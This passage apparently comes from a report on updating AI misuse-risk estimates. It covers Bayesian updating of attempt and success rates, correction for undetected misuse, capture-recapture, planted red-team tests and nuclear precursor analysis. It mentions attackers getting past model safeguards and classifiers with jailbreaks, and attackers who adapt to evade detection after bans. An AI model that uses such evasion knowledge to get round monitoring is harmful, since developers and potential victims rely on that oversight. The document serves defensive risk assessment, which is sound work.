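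Adding a node for the attackers' own skill would let assessors correct the estimate for the AI model further. If investigators learned that a fluent human had written the email, that estimate should fall back towards 40%. A list of separate parameters doesn't link the attackers' skill to the AI model's, so an assessor could easily credit the AI model with the human's work.

Neither published approach is ready to use in this way. The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones that cannot calculate what success at one step implies about another. The phishing network could in principle, but Jackson and colleagues present it as an illustration and acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities.

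### What misuse evidence can show about each parameter

| Parameter | What cases can show | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many attackers the developer catches, and how often they try | How many it misses, and how many use other tools |
| Safeguard failures | Which methods got past the safeguards | Harmful requests that looked ordinary |
| Success at each step | How far an attack got while the attacker was using the AI model | What happened afterwards on the victim's systems |
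| Damage | Losses that victims report | Losses that they don't |
| Added effect of AI | What the AI model did | What the attacker would have managed without it |
| Mass-casualty outcomes | Early attempts and preparations | Whether a completed attack would have worked |

**Attempts** are partly observable, but the developer has to count them using the threat model's definition. A phishing campaign may involve thousands of emails, and Murray and colleagues count an attack as starting only when a target clicks. An investigator who records one campaign as one attempt could underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of thousands.

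**Safeguard failures** are also partly observable, but the nine cyber models leave safeguards out. They assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, because people were still getting around the safeguards of leading models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access to the dangerous capabilities. Misuse cases could help estimate that chance if investigators count attackers as well as requests. If a safeguard blocks 90% of harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

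How a developer releases an AI model also affects this factor. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the estimated harm by a number that is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower for restricted access and potentially higher if anyone can download the model. This number has the weakest evidence of any input to their cyber model. A developer that serves both vetted customers and the public could improve the estimate by comparing misuse in the two groups, if it monitored both equally closely.

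**Damage** is visible mainly to victims, and many of them never report it. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the larger one includes spending on defence, but reported losses alone would clearly understate the harm.

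**The added effect of AI** is much harder to isolate. Jackson and colleagues report that phishing attacks recorded by an industry group roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. AI improved greatly over those years, but criminals' incentives and methods also changed. Murray and colleagues see the same difficulty in checking their models against threat intelligence, because AI capabilities and attack trends are changing at the same time.

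Experiments can more easily separate what AI adds from what an attacker could do without it. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for conventional ones. Emails by human experts did about as well as the AI-written ones. AI would therefore help someone who would otherwise have sent a generic message far more than it would help an expert, who would mainly save time. Estimating AI's added effect requires both experiments, which can measure how much it helps each kind of attacker, and misuse cases, which can show which kind is using the AI model.

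**Mass-casualty outcomes** are almost unobservable. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. The lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the estimate can reasonably go, as Murray and colleagues point out, but most of those years came before today's AI models. A developer that closes ten accounts whose owners were asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous learns something about how often people try, but almost nothing about whether any of them could have produced a working weapon or how many people would have died.

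Average damage can also depend heavily on a few extreme events. When it does, Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the risk, and they recommend modelling the extreme events separately. Many small cases should not by themselves lower an estimate for a disaster that none of them resembles.

### When a case fits no scenario

The earlier ransomware example predicted 20 successful attacks a year at $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose the payroll attack, which reached 300 firms through one software supplier, also cost each firm $500,000. It would add $150 million, for a total of $160 million from 21 attacks. An assessor could match that total in the old threat model by raising the average damage per attack to about $7.6 million.

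The adjusted threat model would then overstate the benefit of some safeguards. If the developer introduced a filter that stopped half of all attacks on individual firms, the model would predict a saving of $80 million. The real saving would be $5 million, because the filter would not affect attacks through the supplier. Correcting this error requires a separate path for attacks through suppliers. Where the two paths share a step, such as hiding malware from security software, they should share a node, so that new evidence about that step changes both.

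Bayesian networks can include a "leak", a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not covered every route. If four of a developer's last 100 misuse cases fitted none of the modelled scenarios, zero would be too low. The true share could well be higher than 4%, since investigators probably recognise familiar attacks more easily than new ones.

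A leak is only a temporary allowance, because it doesn't show which safeguard would help. Jackson and colleagues stress that both the structure of a network and its numbers need regular review. Some new scenarios also have no baseline to adjust. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, multiplying a baseline of zero attempts by any effect of AI still gives zero, so assessors have to estimate the number of attempts directly.

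Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios favour attacks that were common in the past. They consider this reasonable because they look only 12 months ahead and expect entirely new kinds of attack to make up little of the risk in that period. But the threat can change considerably within a year. Jackson and colleagues describe an extortion campaign from early 2025 in which a person remained heavily involved in directing the AI. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A threat model in which human working time limits the number of targets would need a new link to show how the AI's autonomy affects the number of attempts.

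### Precise figures and expert disagreement

A precise figure from these methods can hide how much the experts disagree. In the ransomware scenario, a few very high values pulled the human experts' average estimate of total risk above at least three-quarters of the values that the computer drew from their answers. An executive who saw only the average would not know that. One expert also estimated that a parameter would be one-third as high with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

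Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific estimates lets experts identify exactly where they differ, which they cannot do if they have all written "significant". Their calculation also takes every parameter from one expert at a time, so the results keep the differences between experts instead of averaging them away at each step. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and yearly losses barely change, the modellers have a clear reason to review it.

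This is a convincing defence of publishing the full results, but it does not justify sending a single figure to a board. A developer should report the range and name the parameter that causes most of the disagreement. More investigation might help if experts disagree mainly about attempts, but more misuse cases probably won't resolve a disagreement about whether a weapon would work.

### Updating a rating in words

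Most developers still describe risk in words rather than numbers. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that companies' cyber thresholds generally contained no probabilities. In an early framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that measure, and the researchers do not know why.

Putting numbers on risk takes a lot of work, which is one practical reason to describe it in words instead. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant threat, and only nine of the 43 experts approached for the ransomware study took part. Jackson and colleagues also note in their workshop paper that there is no agreed method. For biological weapons in particular, a careful judgement in words may convey the uncertainty more honestly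 than a number based on almost no data.

Developers can still update such judgements consistently if they define terms such as "moderate" and "high". Wisakanto and colleagues use bands of likelihood and severity with written assumptions, but their bands span whole orders of magnitude, so a threefold rise could easily stay within one band. A developer might instead define "moderate" as 10 to 30 successful attacks a year and "high" as 30 to 100. In the ransomware example, tripling the attempts raises the number of successful attacks from 20 to 60, which would move the rating from moderate to high.

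It also helps to rate each parameter separately. In a single overall rating, a rise in attempts and an improvement in safeguards could cancel out, hiding both changes. For each new case, two assessors could each write down which rating they would change and why before they discuss it. This follows the procedure in the ransomware study, where experts made their own estimates, then discussed and revised them.

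A developer can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model, and the reasons given for them, then sent it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was easy because the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and it involved only one person. A developer could repeat it with its own ratings and several assessors, telling them beforehand that such tests happen but not which documents contain them.

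## Updating estimates from few and incompletely detected cases

An assessor who knows which parameter a misuse case affects still has to decide how much to change it. Suppose the developer in the payroll example has added attacks through software suppliers to its threat model and expects criminals to use its AI model to attempt about two such attacks a year. Six months later, investigators have found three attempts. That is a pace of six a year, but chance could explain much of the difference, and the investigators have probably missed some attempts. Standard statistical methods can deal with both problems, and most of the arithmetic is simple.

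### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has seen new evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. Evidence therefore supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than it is overall.

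The rule is often easier to use with odds. An assessor multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false. The tutorial *Bayesian Thinking for Threat Intelligence* compares two signs that attackers have taken over a computer. An antivirus alarm appears on 95% of compromised machines and 8% of clean ones, a ratio of about 12. Traffic to a known attacker's server appears on 85% of compromised machines and 0.1% of clean ones, a ratio of 850. If one machine in 100 is compromised, the alarm raises the probability that a machine is compromised from 1% to about 11%, while the traffic raises it to about 90%. Likewise, a flag from a misuse classifier that catches nearly every attacker can be weak evidence about an account if the classifier also flags many innocent customers.

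### Updating attempts and success rates

When estimating attempts per year, each possible rate is a hypothesis. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate of *λ* per year, the number in *t* years follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λt*. A gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/*b* can describe the assessor's uncertainty about *λ*. Gamma(*a*, *b*) roughly represents the knowledge of someone who has watched for *b* years and seen *a* attempts.

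After k attempts in t years, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes a Gamma(a + k, b + t) posterior. The developer's prior is Gamma(2, 1), with a mean of 2 attempts per year. If its investigators notice every attempt, three cases in half a year give Gamma(5, 1.5), with a mean of 3.33. There is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 1.3 and 6.1 attempts per year.

The value of b determines how quickly evidence changes the prior. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, with the weight acting like the size of an imaginary dataset. A developer could ask its experts how many months of observation it would take to outweigh their opinion.

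The chance that an attempt succeeds must lie between 0 and 1, so it needs a different distribution. Beta(a, b) roughly represents what someone knows after seeing a successes and b failures, and its mean is a/(a + b). In the beta-binomial model, each new success adds one to a, and each new failure adds one to b.

Suppose the developer's prior for success is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, and one of the three attempts succeeded. The posterior is Beta(2, 11), with a mean of about 15%. Expected successful attacks rise from 0.2 a year (2 attempts × 10%) to about 0.5 (3.33 attempts × 15%), if the two estimates are independent. An assessor who started with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, would lower their estimate from 50% to 40% after the same three cases.

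The assessor should leave attempts that a ban interrupted out of the success calculation instead of counting them as failures.

### Correcting for missed attempts

Investigators rarely notice every attempt. Let m be the expected number of attempts in a period and p the detection probability. If n attempts occur, the investigators can find k of them in C(n, k) different combinations. Adding up the probabilities for every possible n gives:

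P(k found) = Σₙ [e^(−m) mⁿ / n!] × C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

Writing n as k + j, where j is the number missed, lets the terms separate:

P(k found) = [e^(−m) (mp)^k / k!] × Σⱼ [m(1 − p)]^j / j!

The last sum equals e^(m(1−p)), which leaves:

P(k found) = e^(−mp) (mp)^k / k!

The number of detected cases also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean mp instead of m, a result statisticians call thinning. Since m = λt, the posterior for the attempt rate λ becomes Gamma(a + k, b + pt). Half a year of monitoring with a detection probability of 0.2 therefore counts as only a tenth of a year of perfect monitoring.

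| Attempts found in half a year | Posterior if investigators notice all attempts | Mean | Posterior if they notice 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Gamma(5, 1.5) | 3.33 | Gamma(5, 1.1) | 4.55 |
| None | Gamma(2, 1.5) | 1.33 | Gamma(2, 1.1) | 1.82 |

If perfect monitoring detects no cases, the estimate falls by a third from its prior mean of 2. With weak monitoring, it falls by only 9%, so six months without a detected case should barely reassure the developer.

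Analysts can easily give too much weight to a lack of detections. *Bayesian Thinking for Threat Intelligence* gives an example in which outside reports have raised the average estimate that attackers are exploiting a software flaw to about 18%. A company's own monitoring then detects no attempts on 100 machines. The tutorial counts these as 100 full observations and presents the resulting estimate of about 6% as correct. If the monitoring would detect only one exploited machine in five, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 14%.

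Assessors also sometimes divide the count by the detection probability. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025), a study of epidemic curves, describes this as a naive correction. Dividing three cases by 0.2 gives 15. Entering all 15 as observations would produce Gamma(17, 1.5), with a mean of 11.3. That estimate is too confident because 12 of the 15 cases were never observed.

The formula also assumes that all three cases are real. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), an automated classifier sorted AI incidents into categories, and between 13% and 93% of its labels were correct, depending on the category. At the low end, most of the cases counted would be mislabeled, so an investigator should confirm cases before an assessor uses them.

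Missed cases can also distort estimates of the success rate. Suppose 10% of misuse attempts succeed, and the developer learns of half the successes, because victims complain, but only 15% of the failures. About 27% of the cases it knows about will then be successes. Collecting more cases in the same way will not correct the estimate.

### Why counts cannot reveal the detection probability

Developers do not know that their detection probability is 0.2. They might describe it as Beta(2, 8), which also has a mean of 0.2 but gives a 90% chance of a value between 4% and 43%. No simple formula then gives the posterior for attempts, but a spreadsheet can calculate it. For many values of p between 0 and 1, it multiplies the prior weight of that value by the chance of finding k cases in half a year:

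weight(p) ∝ p(1 − p)⁷ × p^k / (1 + p/2)^(2+k)

It then uses these weights to average the mean rate for each p, which is (2 + k)/(1 + p/2). The resulting mean is 4.27 attempts a year with three cases and 1.83 with none.

The three cases also raise the average estimate of the detection probability from 0.20 to 0.35, although nobody has tested the monitoring. Three detected cases were unlikely under the priors, so the update raises both the estimated number of attempts and the estimated detection probability. How much each rises depends largely on the prior for attempts, so a developer should not report the 0.35 as a measurement of its monitoring.

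More cases would not solve this, because the expected count depends only on the product λp. Thirty attempts a year with a detection probability of 0.2 produce three expected cases in six months, as do 15 attempts a year with a probability of 0.4. If a developer doubles its detection probability, the expected count doubles, as it would if misuse doubled. Doubling the detection effort may have a smaller effect. If one team finds 20% of attempts and a second, independent team also finds 20%, together they find 36%, so the expected count rises by 80%. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that the counts are always consistent with perfect detection, so an analyst who ignores missed cases will see nothing wrong in the data.

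A longer record does not necessarily help either. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that, in one common model of counts over time, constant under-reporting can look exactly like past events affecting later ones.

Crime reports have the same problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) covers 1,973 US colleges. Reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while student numbers hardly changed. The results suggest that students became more likely to report assaults over the study period, so the rise in reports does not show an equal rise in assaults. Some colleges reported no assaults in a year, including one with 36,000 students.

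Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey that asks people about crimes they did not report to separate reporting from incidence. Outside information of this kind is essential because vague priors for both quantities can produce an infinite expected rate, as shown in earlier work by Moreno and Girón that they cite. In the supplier example, replacing the Gamma(2, 1) prior with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to add little information, raises the mean from 4.27 to 119 attempts a year.

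### Measuring detection

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes two ways to separate the true rate from the reporting rate. Analysts can use some counts they know are complete, or they can use outside knowledge about reporting. Anthropic's search of its contractors' messages came close to a complete count. Developers can rarely search this thoroughly, but they have several other ways to estimate how much misuse they detect.

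**Planted test cases** are the most direct way to estimate what share of misuse investigators detect. Red-teamers carry out harmless imitations of misuse from ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators, and count how many the investigators find. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a similar approach. It measures the error rates of AI-text detectors on text of known origin and includes them in its estimate for the whole web.

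If investigators find 10 of 50 planted cases, Beta(2, 8) becomes Beta(12, 48). The mean detection rate is still 20%, but the 90% range narrows to about 12–29%. With the Jeffreys prior, this lowers the estimate from 119 attempts a year to 39. Fifty tests can therefore be much more useful than another few months of counting cases.

Planted misuse cases give a reliable estimate of the detection probability only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Red-teamers who use last year's published methods will probably make the monitoring look better than it is. Red-teamers should imitate both careless and skilled attackers, and the developer should calculate a separate detection probability for each. The investigators must not know which accounts belong to the test, and the developer has to remove the planted cases from its misuse count afterwards.

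Reviewers can also read a random sample of conversations that no detector flagged. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users who abuse chatbots, mainly checked messages that its detectors had flagged. Those checks show how many alarms are false but not how much abuse the detectors miss. A small check of 29 unflagged messages found four missed cases, or 14%, with an uncertainty range of 5.5% to 31%. If that sample was representative, the detectors could have missed a very large number of cases, because most messages are unflagged. Random sampling is much less useful for rare crimes. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious attack, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one.

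**Capture-recapture** compares two detectors. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose a classifier finds 12 criminal operations in a quarter, a separate search of payment records finds 10, and four appear in both lists. The classifier found four of the 10 operations in the payment search, which suggests that it finds 40% of all operations. Twelve is 40% of 30, so the estimated total is 30. In general:

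estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of operations in each list, and m is the number in both. Chapman's version is better suited to small samples, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives it as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. The resulting estimate is 27.6 operations. The two detectors found 18 different operations, so together they would have noticed about 65% of the estimated total.

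*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the basic method. The population must not change between the two searches, every case must be equally easy to find, the searches must be independent, and analysts must match cases correctly. AI misuse can violate all four:

- If staff close an account as soon as the classifier flags it, the payment search may never see the operation. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.
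- Careless criminals are easier for both detectors to find. Suppose there are 20 careless operations, of which each detector finds 60%, and 20 careful ones, of which each finds 10%. The formula gives about 26 operations instead of 40.
- If investigators search payment records only after the classifier has flagged an account, they have one detector, not two.
- If analysts fail to recognise two of the four shared operations because the names differ, the simple formula gives 60 instead of 30.

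Positive dependence, where a case in one list is more likely to be in the other, makes the estimated total too low. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes positive dependence as common in human rights work, and recommends checking how the answer changes under different degrees of dependence. In this example, the estimate of 30 becomes 42 if the odds that one detector finds an operation are twice as high when the other has found it, and 24 if they are half as high. The lists alone cannot show which estimate is right. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that, without further assumptions, the number missing from both lists could be any whole number.

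Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method against known totals by replaying AI agents' recorded actions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The estimates combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. The 95% range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if another 23 runs with technical faults are counted as failures. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both.

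In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the third record could not capture. The range then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before, so a narrow range is no evidence that the method is working. The experiment involved lost records, and people hiding from detection will probably be harder to handle. A developer should use detectors that depend on different evidence, and check how they work before comparing their lists.

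Later outside reports also help estimate the share of operations that the developer detects. Suppose victims, police and other companies describe 16 criminal operations over the next two years, and the developer's files already contain four of them. Beta(2, 8) then becomes Beta(6, 20), with a mean of 23%. This assumes that the operations outsiders learn of are typical, that their reports have had time to arrive, and that someone can match them to accounts. The developer must also leave out reports that exist only because it warned the victims.

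Operations that become public are unlikely to be typical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that none estimates how often incidents occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to correct incident counts for reporting delays, levels of AI use and media attention. It found such calculations inadequate for judging risk without experts. Outside reports are therefore better for checking whether a detection estimate is far too high than for determining its exact value.

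### Linked cases and attackers who adapt

The Poisson calculation treats the three supplier attacks as independent. If one group was behind all of them, the developer has found one operation instead of three. With a detection probability of 0.2, the posterior mean would then be 2.73 operations a year instead of 4.55. The assessor should estimate attempts per operation separately, because the damage may depend on both the number of operations and the number of attempts in each.

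A group with several accounts is also easier to find. If investigators have a 20% chance of noticing each of three accounts, and noticing one leads them to the rest, they have a 49% chance of finding the group. That lowers the estimate further, to 2.41 operations a year. Under the same assumptions, investigators would have a more than 99% chance of finding the Bangladeshi operator in Anthropic's September report, who used 29 accounts. A developer could therefore have an almost complete list of the clumsiest groups and still miss most attackers who use one account carefully.

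When analysts can't tell which cases are linked, they can use a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. In Theodoro's simulations, when logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, the 95% range contained the true value only 56% of the time. Making the range 2.5 to 3 times as wide to reflect the extra variation restored this to 95% in that test.

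If two threat reports rely on the same original source, an assessor who updates separately on each report counts the same evidence twice.

After a ban, an attacker may give up, return under a new name or move to another company's model. Those who return may know what exposed them and be harder to detect. If there are 30 attempts a year and the detection probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after a wave of bans, the expected number of detected cases falls from six to three a year. The developer could easily conclude that the bans had halved misuse. It should repeat the planted tests after a large wave of bans, using red-teamers who know what investigators looked for last time.

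### Carrying evidence from an old model to a new one

When the developer releases a new AI model, misuse cases from the old model are still useful but deserve less weight. One method is to multiply both parameters of the gamma distribution by a discount. A discount of 0.5 turns Gamma(5, 1.1) into Gamma(2.5, 0.55). The mean is still 4.55, but the 90% range widens from 1.8–8.3 to 1.0–10.1.

New evidence can then change the estimate faster. If investigators find two attempts with the new AI model in its first three months, and the detection probability is still 0.2, the mean rises to 7.5. Without the discount it would rise to 6.1.

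Another method discounts only the new cases and keeps the original prior at full weight. Counting half of the three cases and half of their monitoring time changes the distribution from Gamma(2, 1) to Gamma(3.5, 1.05), which has a mean of 3.33. This moves the estimate back towards the original judgement, so it makes sense only if the assessor still believes that judgement. Otherwise the developer would lower its estimate of misuse simply because it had released another model.

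No statistical rule gives the correct discount. Since evidence about what attackers want probably carries over better than evidence about what they can achieve, the developer might give its attempt data half weight and its success data one-fifth weight. With the original Beta(1, 9) prior for success, the single success in three attempts would then raise the estimate from 10% to 11% instead of 15%.

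Discounting the whole distribution increases the uncertainty but does not change the average. If tests show that the new model is much better at finding flaws in suppliers' software, the assessor has to raise the average as well. The assessor may also need to re-estimate the detection probability, because the new model may have different classifiers or products.

### When the prior decides the answer

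With a detection probability of 0.2, the three supplier cases would by themselves suggest 30 attempts a year. The posterior mean is only 4.55 because the developer gave its prior ten times as much weight as the six months of weak monitoring. Other priors with the same mean of 2 produce very different results:

| How much observation the prior is worth | Prior | Mean after three cases | Mean after none |
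|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Gamma(20, 10) | 2.28 | 1.98 |
| One year | Gamma(2, 1) | 4.55 | 1.82 |
| Three months | Gamma(0.5, 0.25) | 10.0 | 1.43 |

A developer should show such a table with its estimate, because readers can't tell from the average alone how much of the result came from the prior. The developer should also choose the prior before seeing the cases. An assessor who chooses it afterwards can get almost any answer in the table, and may well prefer one that allows the release to continue.

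The assessor can also check whether the evidence was plausible under the prior. With a Gamma(2, 1) prior and a detection probability of 0.2, the developer should have expected to detect 0.2 cases in half a year, and the chance of detecting three or more was about 0.3%. A result that unlikely is a reason to check the assumptions before accepting the updated estimate of 4.55. The original estimate may have been too low, the monitoring may be better than assumed, or one group may be behind all three cases. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar test for whole risk models, which checks whether they would have predicted incidents that later occurred.

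Sometimes the range of plausible estimates is too wide to be useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives no estimate when that range covers more than a factor of 100, and reports this as a finding. A developer could adopt the same rule to avoid presenting a guess as a measurement, but would still have to decide what to do about the risk.

### What zero catastrophes can show

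Suppose an assessor expects AI misuse to cause a catastrophe once in 100 years and gives this estimate the weight of a century of observation, using a Gamma(1, 100) prior for the annual rate. After three years without a catastrophe, the posterior is Gamma(1, 103), and the expected rate has fallen from 1% a year to 0.97%. The estimate changes little because three years is too short to learn much about an event that rare. Incomplete detection is a smaller problem here, because people would notice a catastrophe even if they did not immediately know that AI was involved.

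Even if catastrophes happened at an average rate of one a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Ruling out a rate of one per 1,000 years with the same 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of observation under similar conditions. Conditions have not stayed similar even over these three years, because today's AI models can do much more than those available at the start.

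Aviation can gather evidence about rare failures from many aircraft at once. Murray and colleagues cite an FAA standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Even so, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would take more than 11 years to accumulate a billion hours. AI developers cannot simply count each customer or conversation as another aircraft, because only a few people may have both the motive and the resources to cause a catastrophe.

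Failed attempts are more informative when the attackers failed on their own than when they were stopped. A prior of Beta(1, 99) puts the mean probability of success at 1%. If ten groups tried to build a weapon with an AI model's help and all failed, the prior would update to Beta(1, 109), and the mean would fall to about 0.9%. If bans stopped all ten groups before they reached a laboratory, the estimate would stay at 1%.

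## How nuclear plants keep risk assessments current

Nuclear regulators, like AI developers, have too few disasters to learn from. Very few US power reactors have suffered core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies lesser events and calculates how close each one came to damaging a core. For this it uses numerical models of how an accident could happen at each plant, which engineers revise as evidence arrives.

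### Event trees and fault trees

The method behind the models is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It became prominent during the Apollo programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied PRA to nuclear power plants.

Analysts start with initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each will happen. An event tree then branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree shows which combinations of broken parts would disable a single system. As the NRC explains, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each combination of failures and add up the results for all sequences with the same outcome. The total for sequences that end in core damage is the core damage frequency.

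Take an invented plant with two emergency diesel generators. It loses grid power about 0.036 times a year, or once in 28 years. Both generators fail in one of every 2,000 such losses, and when they do, operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. This sequence contributes:

0.036 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents a year

That is about once in 560,000 years. If each generator failed once in 200 starts and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 40,000 starts. The example uses a higher rate, one in 2,000, because contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both. AI safeguards can share weaknesses too, since a jailbreak that gets a model to answer may also get past the classifier that checks the answer.

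### When a plant must update its assessment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls an assessment "living" if analysts update it as necessary to match the plant's current design and operation. They must also document it so that a reader can trace each part of the model to plant information or to an analyst's assumption. A new pump, ten years of test results on an existing pump, or new research on local earthquakes can each require a revision.

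US rules in force in 2025 set a fixed interval for updating risk assessments only for reactors with a combined licence, a newer type that covers both construction and operation. These reactors had to upgrade their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) every four years, but only two operating reactors, both at Vogtle in Georgia, had such a licence. Older plants that used PRA to justify lighter requirements for some equipment had to review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, which usually means every three or four years. The IAEA also recommends a broad safety review, including the PRA, about every ten years.

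Even these models have large gaps. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency finished adding earthquakes to its standard plant models only in December 2017, and most of the models still left out fires or floods inside the plant. Yet a 1975 fire inside the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has one of the highest accident probabilities the NRC has calculated, at 40%. When a model omits a hazard, analysts have to judge the added risk from other studies.

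### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal reduced the flow of water to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. An instrument showed the water level rising, so operators cut back emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water. The reactor was at only about 9% power, and the operators found the open valve and stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

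Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators misread the same instrument and cut back emergency cooling, but this reactor had been running at nearly full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company did not pass such instructions on. It also had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

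The government had also neglected operating experience. According to a 1979 NRC paper, the agency's predecessor had created an office to evaluate this experience but had never fully staffed it. In 1978, outside reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study urged the NRC to analyse precursors, meaning events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. In January 1979, two months before the accident, Congress's audit office recommended a system for analysing the event reports that plants were already sending in.

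NRC analysts later gave the 1977 event a core damage probability of one in 1,000. That estimate would have been a reason to pay attention to the event, but to decide what to do, operators in Pennsylvania needed to know that the indicated water level could rise while the reactor was losing coolant. Similarly, an AI developer that ranks misuse cases by numerical score would still have to tell the people who run its safeguards how each attack worked.

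### The reporting system after the accident

In July 1979, the NRC approved an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, according to the NRC's *Task I.E*. The office was independent of the agency's other offices. Its job included sending lessons back to plants and assessing how well the whole agency was learning from experience (NRC, 1998). When the commissioners moved the office's precursor work to the research division in 1998, they insisted that the work remain independent of licensing.

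Power companies set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's *SEE-IN Program Description* outlines a programme in which INPO screens event reports, investigates some events at the plant, and circulates the results. Each power company has one process for learning from its own events and another, missing in 1977, for learning from events elsewhere.

In July 1983, the NRC adopted a new rule on licensee event reports, which plants must submit after certain failures and shutdowns. Reporting on individual components remained voluntary. INPO had taken over the database of component reports by January 1982, and the NRC checked twice a year how well INPO was running it. From 1980, regulators also exchanged reports of foreign incidents through the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.

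### How the NRC analyses a precursor

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979. Its main aim is to measure the risk from all US plants together, not to grade individual ones, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains. The programme works as follows:

1. **Screen the reports.** Idaho National Laboratory checks each event report against a list of criteria. One criterion is deliberately open and lets reviewers keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports go no further.
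2. **Look for overlaps.** An NRC analyst searches other reports from the same plant, going back up to a year, for equipment that was out of service at the same time. Two minor faults can be serious together. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions often shows that the event was not a precursor.
3. **Put the event into the plant model.** The analyst changes the NRC's model of that plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed counts as failed, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing. The analyst also considers whether operators could have repaired or replaced the failed equipment in time.
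4. **Calculate the probability.** If an initiating event occurred, the result is the conditional probability of core damage, given that event. If equipment was out of service but nothing else happened, the result is the increase in core damage probability over the period it was out. When both apply, the NRC uses the higher figure.
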